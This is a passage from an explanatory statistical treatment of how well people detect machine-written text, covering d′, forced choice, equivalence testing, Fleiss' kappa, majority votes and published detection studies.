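The measure d′ is free of bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is particularly doubtful. Researchers can test it with graded answers but not with plain yes/no verdicts, because each step on a scale from "definitely human" to "definitely machine" acts as a separate threshold with its own hit rate and false alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths. Many experiments already collect confidence ratings that researchers could use in this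 way.

Pooling judges before calculating d′ can lower the result when some judges say "machine" more readily than others. Suppose one judge has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and a more reluctant judge has rates of 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of 1, but their pooled rates of 67% and 33% give a d′ of 0.88. The figures in the table come from pooled rates, so they probably understate what individual judges could do.

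The d′ formula fails when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because z is infinite at those values. The majority vote of the five experts identified 149 of 150 machine-written articles and flagged none of the 150 human-written ones, so its false-alarm rate was 0. A common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of articles of each kind. This gives the majority a d′ of about 5.

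### Why a forced choice reduces bias

In a forced choice, the judge picks whichever of two texts seems more machine-like. The judge doesn't have to decide how machine-like a text must seem before calling it machine-written, and even a judge who suspects every text has to accept one of the two as human. The share of correct choices then measures sensitivity directly, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, provided the judge doesn't favor one of the options beforehand.

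Judges can still prefer one position. If the experimenter places the machine on the left or right at random, someone who always clicks the left-hand chat will score 50% on average, however well they could have told the two apart. This habit can't raise anyone's expected score.

The baseline follows from the number of options. It is one half with two texts and one third with three.

Percentages from paired and single texts aren't interchangeable, because comparing two texts side by side is easier than judging one alone. A judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias would be right 69% of the time with single texts and 76% with pairs. The language-model researchers who scored 87.6% in nine languages mostly judged pairs. If all of their tasks had been pairs, judges with the same ability would have scored about 79% on single texts, still far ahead of most panels.

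### Scores below chance

A score well below the baseline needs explaining as much as one well above it. WISE, a website for teaching statistics, gives the example of a man whose deafness is in doubt. He reports hearing something in half of the silent trials but only 10% of the trials with a sound. A deaf man would say "yes" equally often in both, but this man's d′ is −1.28, so he must be hearing the sounds and denying it.

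A mistaken belief about how machines write can make judges score below chance (a negative d′), as if they were deliberately answering wrong, though they have no reason to do so. A negative d′ can also come from luck in a small sample, or from judges who mix up the buttons.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* that mistaken beliefs can cancel out a real ability to recognize AI text. Participants read profiles for job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by real users and some by language models. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is at chance. Paying them for correct answers didn't help.

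The profiles did contain usable clues. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be machine-written, and participants were 8% more likely to call them machine-written. But participants were also 5% more likely to say "machine" when a profile had grammatical problems, even though such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also took long words and rare word pairs as signs of a machine, when both were more common in the human profiles. Family topics and the word "I" made profiles seem human, though they were no more common in human profiles than in machine ones.

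In a separate task, Jakesch and colleagues asked other people whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, which was better than people did when they tried to identify machine-written profiles directly.

The researchers then trained software to predict which profiles participants would take for human and used it to select machine profiles. New participants called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time and real people's profiles human 51.7% of the time. With equal numbers of each, these rates correspond to an accuracy of 43% and a d′ of −0.36. Selecting which machine profiles to show lowered accuracy from chance to clearly below it.

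In a 2024 experiment on poetry, judges scored below chance without any such selection. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* that readers correctly identified the source of poems 46.6% of the time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five written by ChatGPT-3.5 in that poet's style. If the 16,340 verdicts were independent, 46.6% would be nearly nine standard errors below 50%.

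"Indistinguishable" is the wrong word for this result, as it is for GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. Reversing every verdict would have given 53.4% accuracy, so the readers were responding to some difference, though not strongly. Porter and Machery suggest that the difference was how easy the poems were to understand. Readers often complained that the human poems didn't make sense, and the ChatGPT poems were easier to follow. People who expect a machine to write nonsense will mistake a difficult T. S. Eliot poem for machine writing.

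In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that nearly all the ChatGPT poems use four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. He proposes classifying a poem as machine-written if it has that form or is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. This rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly, and most of the human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's own sonnets. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates that figure. The rule was also right for 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of poems in English, but these were all written by people, so the result only shows how often the rule mistakes human poems for machine-written ones.

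Davis expects that readers would score very high if they first saw five examples of each kind. They had received no examples, and most of them rarely read poetry.

The most extreme result came from the live games, where interrogators who compared a person with GPT-4.5 in its persona picked the person in only 27% of rounds. This forced-choice score converts to a d′ of −0.86. The players of *Human or Not?* had a d′ of 0.87, so the two groups separated people from machines about equally well, but the interrogators usually mistook the machine for the person.

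### When "not significant" means "not enough games"

When judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly from 50%, many papers conclude that the judges can't tell the sources apart. The same result can also occur because the experiment was too small to detect their ability.

LLaMa, for example, passed among the undergraduates with 49 wins in 108 games. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.08, although the z-score printed beside it (−0.96) corresponds to 0.17 in a one-sided test; neither is significant. The 95% interval for LLaMa's true win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the data are compatible both with interrogators choosing LLaMa as the human slightly more often than the real person and with their identifying it correctly in 64% of rounds. If the true win rate had been 40%, a test of this size would have missed the shortfall from 50% about a third of the time.

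Smaller experiments make it easier for a machine to pass under this rule. ELIZA won 23% of its rounds in the five-minute games. If a program with that win rate played only ten rounds, its score would be statistically indistinguishable from chance about seven times in ten.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result. Their ELIZA check shows that the experiment could detect a gap of 27 points, but not that it could detect a gap of five or ten points.

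Statisticians use equivalence testing for this situation. Lakens (2017) explains that researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because a result isn't significant, and recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides what difference would be too small to matter. If that is five percentage points, acceptable win rates run from 45% to 55%. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a true rate of 45% or lower, and whether they rule out 55% or higher. Only if both tests succeed can the researcher call the machine equivalent to a person, within that margin. Under this procedure, it is harder for a machine to pass in a small experiment.

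The method became popular among psychologists repeating doubtful experiments. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* mentions Daryl Bem's precognition studies, where researchers wanted a way to say that an effect was too small to count as a successful replication.

Both tests pass if the 90% interval lies entirely inside the chosen range. For LLaMa's 49 wins, that interval is about 38% to 53%, so it fails when the margin is five points and would pass only with a margin of about 13. GPT-4.5 would also fail, because interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, which is far above the range. An equivalence test would therefore not have shown either model to be indistinguishable from people.

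The number of verdicts needed is easy to estimate. For a win rate near 50%, one verdict has a variance of 0.25. Each one-sided test at the 5% level contributes a z-value of 1.645. For an 80% chance that both tests succeed, each may fail at most 10% of the time, which contributes 1.282. With a margin of 0.05, this gives:

*n* = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

Showing that judges score within ten points of chance takes about 215 verdicts if their true rate is exactly 50%. Halving the margin to five points quadruples the number to about 860, and if the true rate is 48%, the five-point margin takes about 1,700. The most-tested machine in the five-minute games played 254 rounds.

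### Verdicts that share a judge or a text

The figure of 860 is for independent verdicts, but most experiments collect many verdicts from each judge or on each text. If one judge reads 60 texts, that judge's habits affect all 60 verdicts, and if 100 judges read the same text, its peculiarities affect all 100.

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants judged whether therapists or ChatGPT had written responses to short case descriptions. They recognized the therapists' responses 56% of the time overall, but 78% of the time for one case and 39% for another. An experiment using only the first case would have suggested that people easily recognize therapists' responses, and one using only the second that they do worse than chance. Recruiting more participants would have made either wrong conclusion look more certain.

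A standard correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of verdicts on each text and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose 43 judges each read the same 20 texts, giving 860 verdicts. If ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 3.1, and the verdicts carry about as much information as 280 independent ones. Porter and Machery collected 16,340 verdicts on only 100 poems, so their result is less certain than nine standard errors would suggest.

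The better solution is a statistical model that estimates the effect of each judge and each text. The d′ calculation extends naturally to one:

z(probability of answering "machine") = −*c* + d′*x* + *u* + *v*

Here *x* is +½ for a machine text and −½ for a human one. Without the last two terms, this is the formula for d′ and *c* written another way. The term *u* is a judge's lean toward "machine", and *v* is a text's tendency to seem machine-made. They are called random effects because the model treats the judges and texts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. If judges or texts vary a lot, the estimate of d′ is more uncertain, because another panel or set of texts might have given a different answer.

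Hack and colleagues used a model of this type, with random effects for both the urologist and the abstract. Adding one for the underlying study, since each study had four abstracts, made no difference. But their model predicted whether a verdict was correct, so its judge term captures each urologist's overall accuracy. It doesn't capture a lean toward answering "human," which makes a judge more accurate on human abstracts and less accurate on AI ones. With only eight judges, such leans can easily distort the comparison between human and AI abstracts, which may be why leaving out one urologist changed two of the three model comparisons.

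The live games avoided part of this problem. Each interrogator met the persona versions of LLaMa and GPT-4.5 at most once each, so no interrogator counted twice toward either model's win rate. However, the human witnesses played several rounds, and a dull witness would have helped every machine they were paired with.

Tabach (2026) shows what happens when an analysis ignores these groupings. The experiment compared two groups of writers who all had the same chatbot, rather than human and machine text as the title, *Can Humans Detect AI?*, suggests. Twenty-one writers produced 41 short opinion pieces about remote work, and the experimenter warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan their submissions. Then 251 people, recruited through Reddit, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and Instagram, gave 1,999 verdicts on pairs of pieces. Each pair had one piece from a warned writer and one from an unwarned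 writer, and the judges chose the one "written by a human". Nobody told them that both writers could use AI.

Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Tabach tested this against 50% with a binomial test, which treats every verdict as independent, and got p = 0.000243. In most pairs neither piece was purely human, so there was no right answer and the 54.1% does not measure accuracy.

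The p-value is also too small. Each piece appeared in nearly 100 pairs. If the pieces had differed only by luck, almost all of them would have won between 40% and 60% of their pairs, but win rates ran from 29.8% to 76.5%. The judges were reacting to particular pieces, so the test should count the 41 pieces instead of the verdicts. Of the 23 warned pieces, 15 won more than half their pairs, compared with 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. An exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.03, and even that test treats the pieces as independent, although almost every writer supplied two.

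Tabach acknowledges that the p-value may be too low and plans a model with random effects for judges and documents. For now, he points out that the result holds for essays for and against remote work, and at different levels of confidence and reading speed. These checks are weaker than they seem because they all reuse the same 21 writers.

One warned writer, who never messaged the chatbot and wrote both pieces unaided, accounts for much of the effect. Judges chose those pieces in 133 of 178 pairs (75%). Without them, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1%, which is no longer significant even in the simple test (p ≈ 0.07). Judges may have recognized the one person who did all their own writing.

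## What agreement between judges shows

Tabach's judges kept choosing the same pieces as "written by a human", although in most pairs neither piece was purely human, so there was no right answer. Judges can agree about a text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it, so researchers measure agreement separately from accuracy, often with Fleiss' kappa. Many papers treat a low kappa as a sign that the task is hard, which is sometimes correct but sometimes nearly the opposite of the truth.

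### How to calculate Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of agreement, the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer, can be high even when judges answer at random. Two judges who each answer "human" at random 80% of the time will agree on about 68% of the texts (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Kappa statistics correct for this chance agreement. Cohen's kappa compares one fixed pair of judges, and *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the idea to larger panels. In Fleiss's version, different people can judge different texts as long as every text has the same number of judges, which suits online experiments where hundreds of people each read a few texts.

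Suppose *n* judges label each text as human or machine. If *m* of them answer "machine" for text *i*, the agreement on that text is the share of pairs of judges who match:

Pᵢ = [*m*(*m* − 1) + (*n* − *m*)(*n* − *m* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

P̄ is the average of these values over all texts. If p̄ is the share of "machine" among all the answers, two judges who answered at random at that rate would agree with probability

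P̄e = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (P̄ − P̄e) / (1 − P̄e)

An extra option such as "unsure" adds another term of the same kind to each sum. Here is an invented panel of four judges and six texts:

| Text | "Machine" answers | "Human" answers | Pairs of judges who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
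| C | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 |

The average agreement P̄ is 24/36, or 0.67. Half of the 24 answers are "machine", so P̄e is 0.5. Kappa is (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.33.

The formula for kappa doesn't use the true source of each text, so the table has no column for it. If a machine wrote A, B and C, the judges were right 20 times out of 24, or 83%. If it wrote A, D and E, they were right 50% of the time, and if it wrote D, E and F, 17%. Kappa is 0.33 in all three cases.

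"Chance" therefore means different things for accuracy and kappa. Chance accuracy is the score of a judge who cannot tell the sources apart. Chance agreement, the baseline for kappa, is how often judges would agree if they kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them without regard to the text. A panel's accuracy can be exactly at chance even when its judges agree far more often than chance.

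A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce given how often the judges use each answer. Values below 0 mean less agreement than that. Kappa doesn't run from −1 to +1 as a correlation does, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* advises that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning. With two possible answers, the lowest Fleiss' kappa for a panel of *n* judges is −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.14 for eight judges, because they can't all disagree with one another. If every judge answers "machine" every time, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because its formula gives 0/0.

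### How much agreement accuracy produces

Judges who are usually right must also agree fairly often, since they are giving the same right answers. A short calculation shows how often.

Let π be the share of machine texts, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the same for every judge. Assume also that judges err independently given the source, so that learning that one judge got a text wrong says nothing about whether another did. Now let *q* be the chance that a judge answers "machine" for a particular text. Two judges agree on that text with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*). Averaging this over the texts gives P̄. The expected agreement P̄e is 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄), and the difference between the two works out to twice the variance of *q* across texts. Dividing by 1 − P̄e leaves

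κ = Var(*q*) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

Kappa is the share of the variation in the judges' answers that comes from differences between the texts. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes reliability in medicine the same way, and notes that reliability falls when the patients are very alike, because the same errors then make up more of the variation.

If a text's source is the only thing that affects the verdict, *q* equals *H* for every machine text and *F* for every human text. Its variance is then π(1 − π)(*H* − *F*)², which gives

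κ = π(1 − π)(*H* − *F*)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

With equal numbers of each kind, and the same accuracy *p* on both, this reduces to (2*p* − 1)². The table adds the labels that many papers attach to kappa values. The biostatisticians Landis and Koch proposed these labels in 1977, and *Determining antenatal medicine exposures in South African women* lists them with their cut-offs.

| Accuracy of each judge | Kappa | Usual label |
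|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | slight |
| 60% | 0.04 | slight |
| 70% | 0.16 | slight |
| 80% | 0.36 | fair |
| 90% | 0.64 | substantial |
| 95% | 0.81 | almost perfect |

Because of the square, agreement falls much faster than accuracy. A panel that is right 70% of the time does better than most panels in this field, yet its agreement would count only as "slight". The square also removes the sign, so judges who are right 10% of the time have the same kappa, 0.64, as judges who are right 90% of the time. Judges can be wrong that often when they all see a difference clearly but attach the wrong label to it.

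Medical researchers have long known of the link between agreement and accuracy, because two doctors who diagnose the same patients are in the same position as two judges. Thompson and Walter, writing in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1988, concluded that kappa, a measure of agreement, can in some circumstances indicate whether measurements are valid as well as repeatable. They warned that the errors of the two measurements may not be independent. This matters a great deal for judges of text, who may make the same errors because they have picked up the same ideas about how ChatGPT writes.

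The formula also assumes that the judges are equally good. If two judges differ in ability, (*H* − *F*)² becomes the product of their separate values of *H* − *F*. A panel of one perfect judge and seven who guess would therefore have a kappa of about 0.

### Five verdicts on each of 3,600 reviews

*Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019) is a good test of the formula because it reports kappa, both error rates and a majority vote for the same texts. The researchers studied whether software could replace people in judging which text generators write most realistically. They trained eleven generators on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films, and added a twelfth, from Google, trained mainly on news. All twelve are primitive by today's standards.

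The researchers mixed 150 reviews from each generator, 1,800 in all, with 1,800 real ones. They put every review in lower case and replaced its rare words with a blank marker. They recruited 900 workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom labelled ten real and ten machine reviews as "real" or "fake", plus a check item whose text gave away the answer. Five people judged each review.

Individual verdicts were right 66.6% of the time. The judges recognised 54.3% of the machine reviews and called 21.0% of the real ones fake. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between judges beyond chance, was 0.27.

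Gârbacea and colleagues treat this as low agreement and as evidence that the task is hard even for people. But judges with these error rates should agree even less. With *H* = 0.543, *F* = 0.210 and equal numbers of each kind, p̄ is 0.376 and the formula gives

κ = 0.25 × 0.332² / (0.376 × 0.624) ≈ 0.12

The judges' kappa is more than twice what it would be if they agreed only because of the kind of author behind each review. Well over half of their agreement must therefore come from differences among reviews with the same kind of author. The kappa implies that, among such reviews, the chance of being called fake had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points.

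Some of those differences come from how hard the texts are to judge. The twelve generators differed widely in quality, and the judges' accuracy varied substantially between them. One sample from the Google model was about bandwidth and operating systems, an odd subject for a customer review. Five people can easily agree, correctly, that such a text is fake. This kind of variation raises kappa without misleading the judges.

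Judges sometimes agree because they react the same way to certain features, whoever wrote the text. Workers said they had marked reviews as fake because of grammatical errors, odd word choice, repetition and contradictions, or because a review was too formal, vague or lacking in emotion. Many real customers also write vague reviews with bad grammar. If five judges all believe that machines write that way, they will agree that those reviews are fake, and they will be wrong.

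A third possibility is that some verdicts scored as wrong were right. Gârbacea and colleagues acknowledge that bots may have written some of the Amazon reviews they counted as human. Judges who unanimously called such a review fake would raise kappa and lower the measured accuracy.

The example shows that inferring accuracy from agreement is unsafe. Someone who knew only that kappa was 0.27 and assumed balanced classes and independent errors would infer an accuracy of about 76%, nearly ten percentage points too high.

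### When a majority vote helps

Combining several verdicts on a text is the cheapest way to improve a panel, and agreement determines how well it works. If five judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, at least three of them are right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If judges err independently, a majority of five who are each right 60% of the time will be right 68% of the time. With judges who are each right 55% of the time, it takes a majority of 25 to reach 69%. When individual accuracy is below 50%, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. Five readers who each had the 46.6% accuracy found for poems by famous poets and ChatGPT would reach a correct majority only about 44% of the time.

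In the review experiment, the majority verdict was right 72.6% of the time, six points more often than a single judge. If the judges had voted independently, the formula, applied separately to the two kinds of review, gives a majority accuracy of 57.9% on machine reviews and 93.4% on real ones, or about 76% overall. The majority's actual accuracy was 57.0% on machine reviews and 88.3% on real ones. Nearly all of the shortfall is in the real reviews, as one would expect if a few of them struck most readers as fake. Adding more judges with the same idea of how machines write would not have corrected the verdicts on those reviews.

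In Russell and colleagues' study, the majority vote of five experts misclassified only one of 300 articles, because the experts' individual mistakes mostly fell on different articles.

A majority vote also works badly when judges lean towards one answer. The eight urologists called 49% of the machine abstracts and 38% of the human ones AI-written. Suppose 190 urologists had those rates and erred independently. A simple majority would miss more than half of the machine abstracts, since slightly fewer than half of the panel would call a typical one AI-written. But if the panel called an abstract AI-written whenever more than about 43% of its members did, it would be right about 95% of the time on both kinds. That figure is optimistic, because it would not hold if the urologists shared even slight opinions about particular abstracts. Still, the calculation shows that a panel's votes can contain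 information that neither the individual verdicts nor the majority reveals.

### Judges who agreed with each other and not with the software

Gârbacea and colleagues also trained seven classifiers on reviews from the same twelve generators, using a pool of about 255,000 machine reviews. On a larger sample from the same sources, the classifiers were right 70% to 78% of the time. All seven were more accurate than individual judges, and five were more accurate than the majority vote.

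The classifiers and the judges ranked the twelve generators in roughly opposite orders. Rank correlations between the individual judges' verdicts and the seven classifiers ranged from −0.66 to −0.81, where −1 means exactly the reverse order. Gated Contexts to Sequences fooled people most often, but the best classifier caught 98% of its reviews. The same classifier caught only 41% of the reviews from one generator trained to fool a classifier, a type the judges found easy to spot.

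The generators that fooled people wrote bland reviews, typically praising the characters and the story and recommending the book to anyone who likes a good read. Each review looks like something a customer might write, but the generator used the same phrases over and over. A classifier can learn this pattern from thousands of reviews, but a judge who sees only ten machine reviews, from unknown generators, has no way to notice it. The generators trained against a classifier used a much more varied vocabulary but produced sentences that didn't make sense.

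People seem to have judged each review by how closely it resembled reviews they had seen before. A standard measure of how many words and phrases a machine review shares with real ones ranked the generators much as the judges did (rank correlation 0.86). When Gârbacea and colleagues scored the classifiers against the judges' majority verdicts instead of the true sources, the negative correlations turned positive. Software that imitated the judges would therefore have been good at predicting which reviews people find convincing but worse at detecting machine-written ones.

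### Low and moderate kappas in recent panels

The formula predicts almost no agreement among the urologists. Kappa should be about 0.01 when 75% of the abstracts are machine-written, the hit rate is 49.3% and the false alarm rate is 37.6%. Hack and colleagues reported −0.009, which does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.67).

The small gap is probably due to chance. With eight judges and sixty abstracts, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.04. Differences in how often the judges answered "AI" could also lower the figure slightly, because Fleiss' formula estimates chance agreement from the panel's pooled answer rate, while Cohen's uses each judge's own rate. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) explains that the pooled form treats all raters as having the same underlying rate. If eight judges answered at random but their rates of saying "AI" had a standard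 deviation of about 13 percentage points, Fleiss' kappa would average about −0.009.

The kappa of about 0 shows that the urologists were not converging on the same abstracts, as Hack and colleagues say. They also list it as a sign that the measured accuracy depends partly on which reviewers they recruited, but it doesn't show that. Eight identical people tossing coins would also have a kappa of about 0, and replacing them with eight others would change the results only by chance. The evidence that the choice of reviewers mattered is that leaving one urologist out changed two of the three comparisons between a model's abstracts and the human ones.

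The near-zero kappa shows that the urologists, unlike the review readers, had no strong shared stereotype, which the accuracy figures don't show. A few human abstracts stood out by their length or their lack of numbers. If all eight judges had called even four of them human for that reason, kappa would have been around 0.06 or 0.07, outside the interval. Some judges may have used these clues, but the panel as a whole did not.

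The eight judges hardly agreed about quality either. The reliability of their average rating was 0.25, which works out to about 0.04 for a single judge's rating. The sixty abstracts described fifteen studies in the same four-part format, and judges have few differences to agree about when texts are so similar.

Kappa was much higher in a 2026 study of Hindi text. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) presents a collection of about a million Hindi texts for testing detectors. To check its quality, four native speakers, two of them specialists in Hindi linguistics, each marked 800 randomly chosen texts as human or machine. Fleiss' kappa for that question was 0.54, which Agrahari and colleagues also interpret as a sign of how difficult it is to tell the two apart.

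If the judges erred independently, a kappa of 0.54 would mean they were right about 87% of the time with equal numbers of human and machine texts, or about 94% if the 800 texts had the same mix as the whole collection, in which only about one text in twelve is human. Either figure would put them among the best panels reported. But they may have shared a mistaken idea of machine Hindi and been right much less often. Agrahari and colleagues know where each text came from and could count the correct answers, but they don't give the judges' accuracy in their account of the agreement scores.

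### Agreement reached by discussion

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, produced the largest rise in kappa of any study here by letting the judges talk to one another. The judges were three computer science undergraduates who were also co-authors of the paper. They labelled 200 texts, 100 by people, 50 by GPT-4 and 50 by GPT-3.5, as human, machine or undecided. When they first worked alone, Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, which would fit an accuracy of about 69% if "undecided" had not been an option.

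All the paper's authors then discussed the texts the three judges had disagreed on. Nobody told the judges the true sources. The judges revised their labels, and kappa rose to 0.94. Any text they still disagreed on was labelled "undecided".

| Final label | Texts | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Human | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Undecided | 94 | 79 | 15 |

The panel was right about all 106 texts it assigned to a source, but this perfect score depends on its having left the other 94 undecided. Most of those were written by machines, and the panel identified 21 of the 100 machine texts. If "undecided" counts as wrong, its accuracy was 53%.

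Ji and colleagues don't report accuracy for the first round, so we can't tell whether the discussion made the judges more accurate or only more alike. Their results suggest that the panel could distinguish the texts better than its labels showed. It never called a machine text human, and 84% of its undecided texts were machine-written. If it had labelled every text it could not confidently call human as machine-written, it would have been right on 185 of 200 texts (92.5%) and wrongly flagged 15% of the human ones. Ji and colleagues take the undecided labels as evidence that many texts belong to neither category, but the labels look just as much like caution from judges who didn't want to accuse anyone without proof.

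The first author led the discussion and consulted other authors about borderline cases. The paper says that the judges did not learn the sources, but it does not say whether the first author knew them. Someone who knows the answers can steer a discussion without meaning to. This may have happened here, since a perfect score on 106 texts is surprising from judges who began with so little agreement, and it is another reason to treat the result with care.

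The kappa of 0.94 is not comparable with the others, whatever effect discussion had on accuracy. When judges work separately, kappa is informative about the texts, because only the texts can make their answers match. After a discussion, the judges' answers match because they have talked. Three judges who had talked each other into the wrong answer for every text would also have scored close to 1.

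### Lopsided answers

Kappa can depend heavily on how evenly the answers are split. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners judged 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the shared verdicts were "yes" and only one was "no". The paper also gives a rearranged version of the data, with the same 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", for which kappa was 0.77.

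*High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes this paradox to nearly all the items belonging to one category, or to at least one rater strongly preferring one answer. In Turing-style experiments, the first is a matter of the base rate and the second is response bias. For judges who recognise 80% of machine texts and mistake 20% of human texts for machine-written ones, the formula gives a kappa of 0.36 when half the texts are machine-written, 0.17 when a tenth are, and 0.04 when one in fifty is. A kappa from a balanced experiment therefore doesn't carry over to a school or journal where few texts are machine-written, which is why Thompson and Walter recommend testing reliability in a population similar to the one where people will use the measurement.

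Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed the coefficient AC1 to avoid the paradox of low kappa despite high agreement. When there are two possible answers and p̄ is the average share of judgments giving one of them, AC1 sets the agreement expected by chance at 2p̄(1 − p̄), while kappa sets it at p̄² + (1 − p̄)². The two values are equal when the answers are evenly split. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the value in AC1 approaches 0 and the value in kappa approaches 1. AC1 therefore stays close to the raw share of agreement, as *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found with diagnoses of personality disorders.

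The choice of statistic can completely change how strong the agreement between judges appears. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct, and they agreed on 84.7% of 568 points. Cohen's kappa was 0.12 ("slight" agreement), while AC1 was 0.81 ("almost perfect").

Kappa is the better measure of whether judges see something in the texts. Judges who answer "human" 90% of the time at random would agree on 82% of texts, but their kappa would be 0, which is correct because nothing in the texts affects their answers. Their AC1 would be 0.78, nearly "almost perfect". PABAK, an adjusted kappa that assumes evenly split answers, has the same problem and would give these judges 0.64. AC1 and the raw percentage are better for showing how often judges agree, whatever the reason. For example,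 a student who wants to know whether a second teacher would probably reach the same verdict on an essay cares how often teachers agree, and not much about whether habit explains it.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common alternative, allows for missing answers and can give partial credit on graded scales, so that "possibly human" and "definitely human" count as closer than "definitely human" and "definitely machine". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that such weighted coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, though their values are even harder to interpret. With only two possible answers and no missing data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical, and for four judges and 800 texts they should differ by less than 0.001. Agrahari and colleagues report an alpha of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.54 for the question of origin,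 so they probably didn't calculate the two from the same complete set of answers.

None of these coefficients has a natural point at which agreement becomes good, and Landis and Koch called the divisions between their labels arbitrary. The labels are especially unhelpful for judges of machine text, because a panel with "fair" agreement is one of the better ones. Even when only a text's source affects the verdicts, a panel needs an accuracy of about 73% to reach "fair" and about 95% to reach "almost perfect".

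### When to report agreement

Agreement is most useful alongside the hit rate and false alarm rate. A researcher can use the formula to calculate the kappa those rates predict and compare it with the observed kappa. A match, as with the urologists, suggests that little besides the source of the texts swayed the judges in the same direction. If the observed kappa is much higher, as with the product reviews, judges gave some texts the same answer for other reasons, and the researcher can look at individual texts to find out whether they were easy or misleading. Publishing the number of "machine" votes for each text would let others do the same.

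Kappa also indicates how much information a large set of verdicts carries. The 18,000 verdicts on product reviews included five for each review, and judges of the same review tended to be right or wrong together. The published rates imply a correlation of about 0.18 between two verdicts on the same review. After the standard correction for shared texts, the 18,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 10,500 independent ones.

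Sometimes nobody knows the true source of a text, as with suspicious reviews on a shopping site, and researchers can only measure how much the judges agree. Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty with diseases for which no test is perfect. *Latent Class Analysis* describes a method that estimates the accuracy of several tests from the pattern of their agreements. Its standard form assumes that the tests' errors are independent among patients with the same true disease status. A researcher could apply the method to judges of text, but the product reviews show that this assumption can fail badly with people. If judges shared a prejudice, the method would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

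Live tests in their usual form can't produce a kappa, because each conversation has only one interrogator. To calculate one, researchers would have to show the transcripts to several readers. The result would measure agreement among those readers, and the interrogators, who chose the questions, might have noticed different things.

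## People and automatic detectors on the same texts

Gârbacea and colleagues' classifiers were more accurate than individual readers of the same product reviews, so even when a panel of readers does no better than chance, software may be able to detect differences they missed. The highest accuracy possible for any judge, human or software, can be derived mathematically.

### The best possible judge

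If a judge knew exactly how often people write each possible text and how often the machine does, the judge should answer "machine" for every text the machine is more likely than people to produce, and "human" for the rest.

Let *A* be the set of texts that a judge labels "machine". The hit rate is *m*(*A*), the chance that a machine text falls in that set, and the false alarm rate is *h*(*A*), the chance that a human text does. With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy is

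½ + ½(*m*(*A*) − *h*(*A*))

The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is the largest value of *m*(*A*) − *h*(*A*) over all choices of *A*. It is 0 when people and the machine write every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV. Suppose that 30% of a machine's essays and 10% of students' essays end by repeating the introduction, and that the essays are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.2, and a judge who answers "machine" for exactly the essays with such endings is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy.

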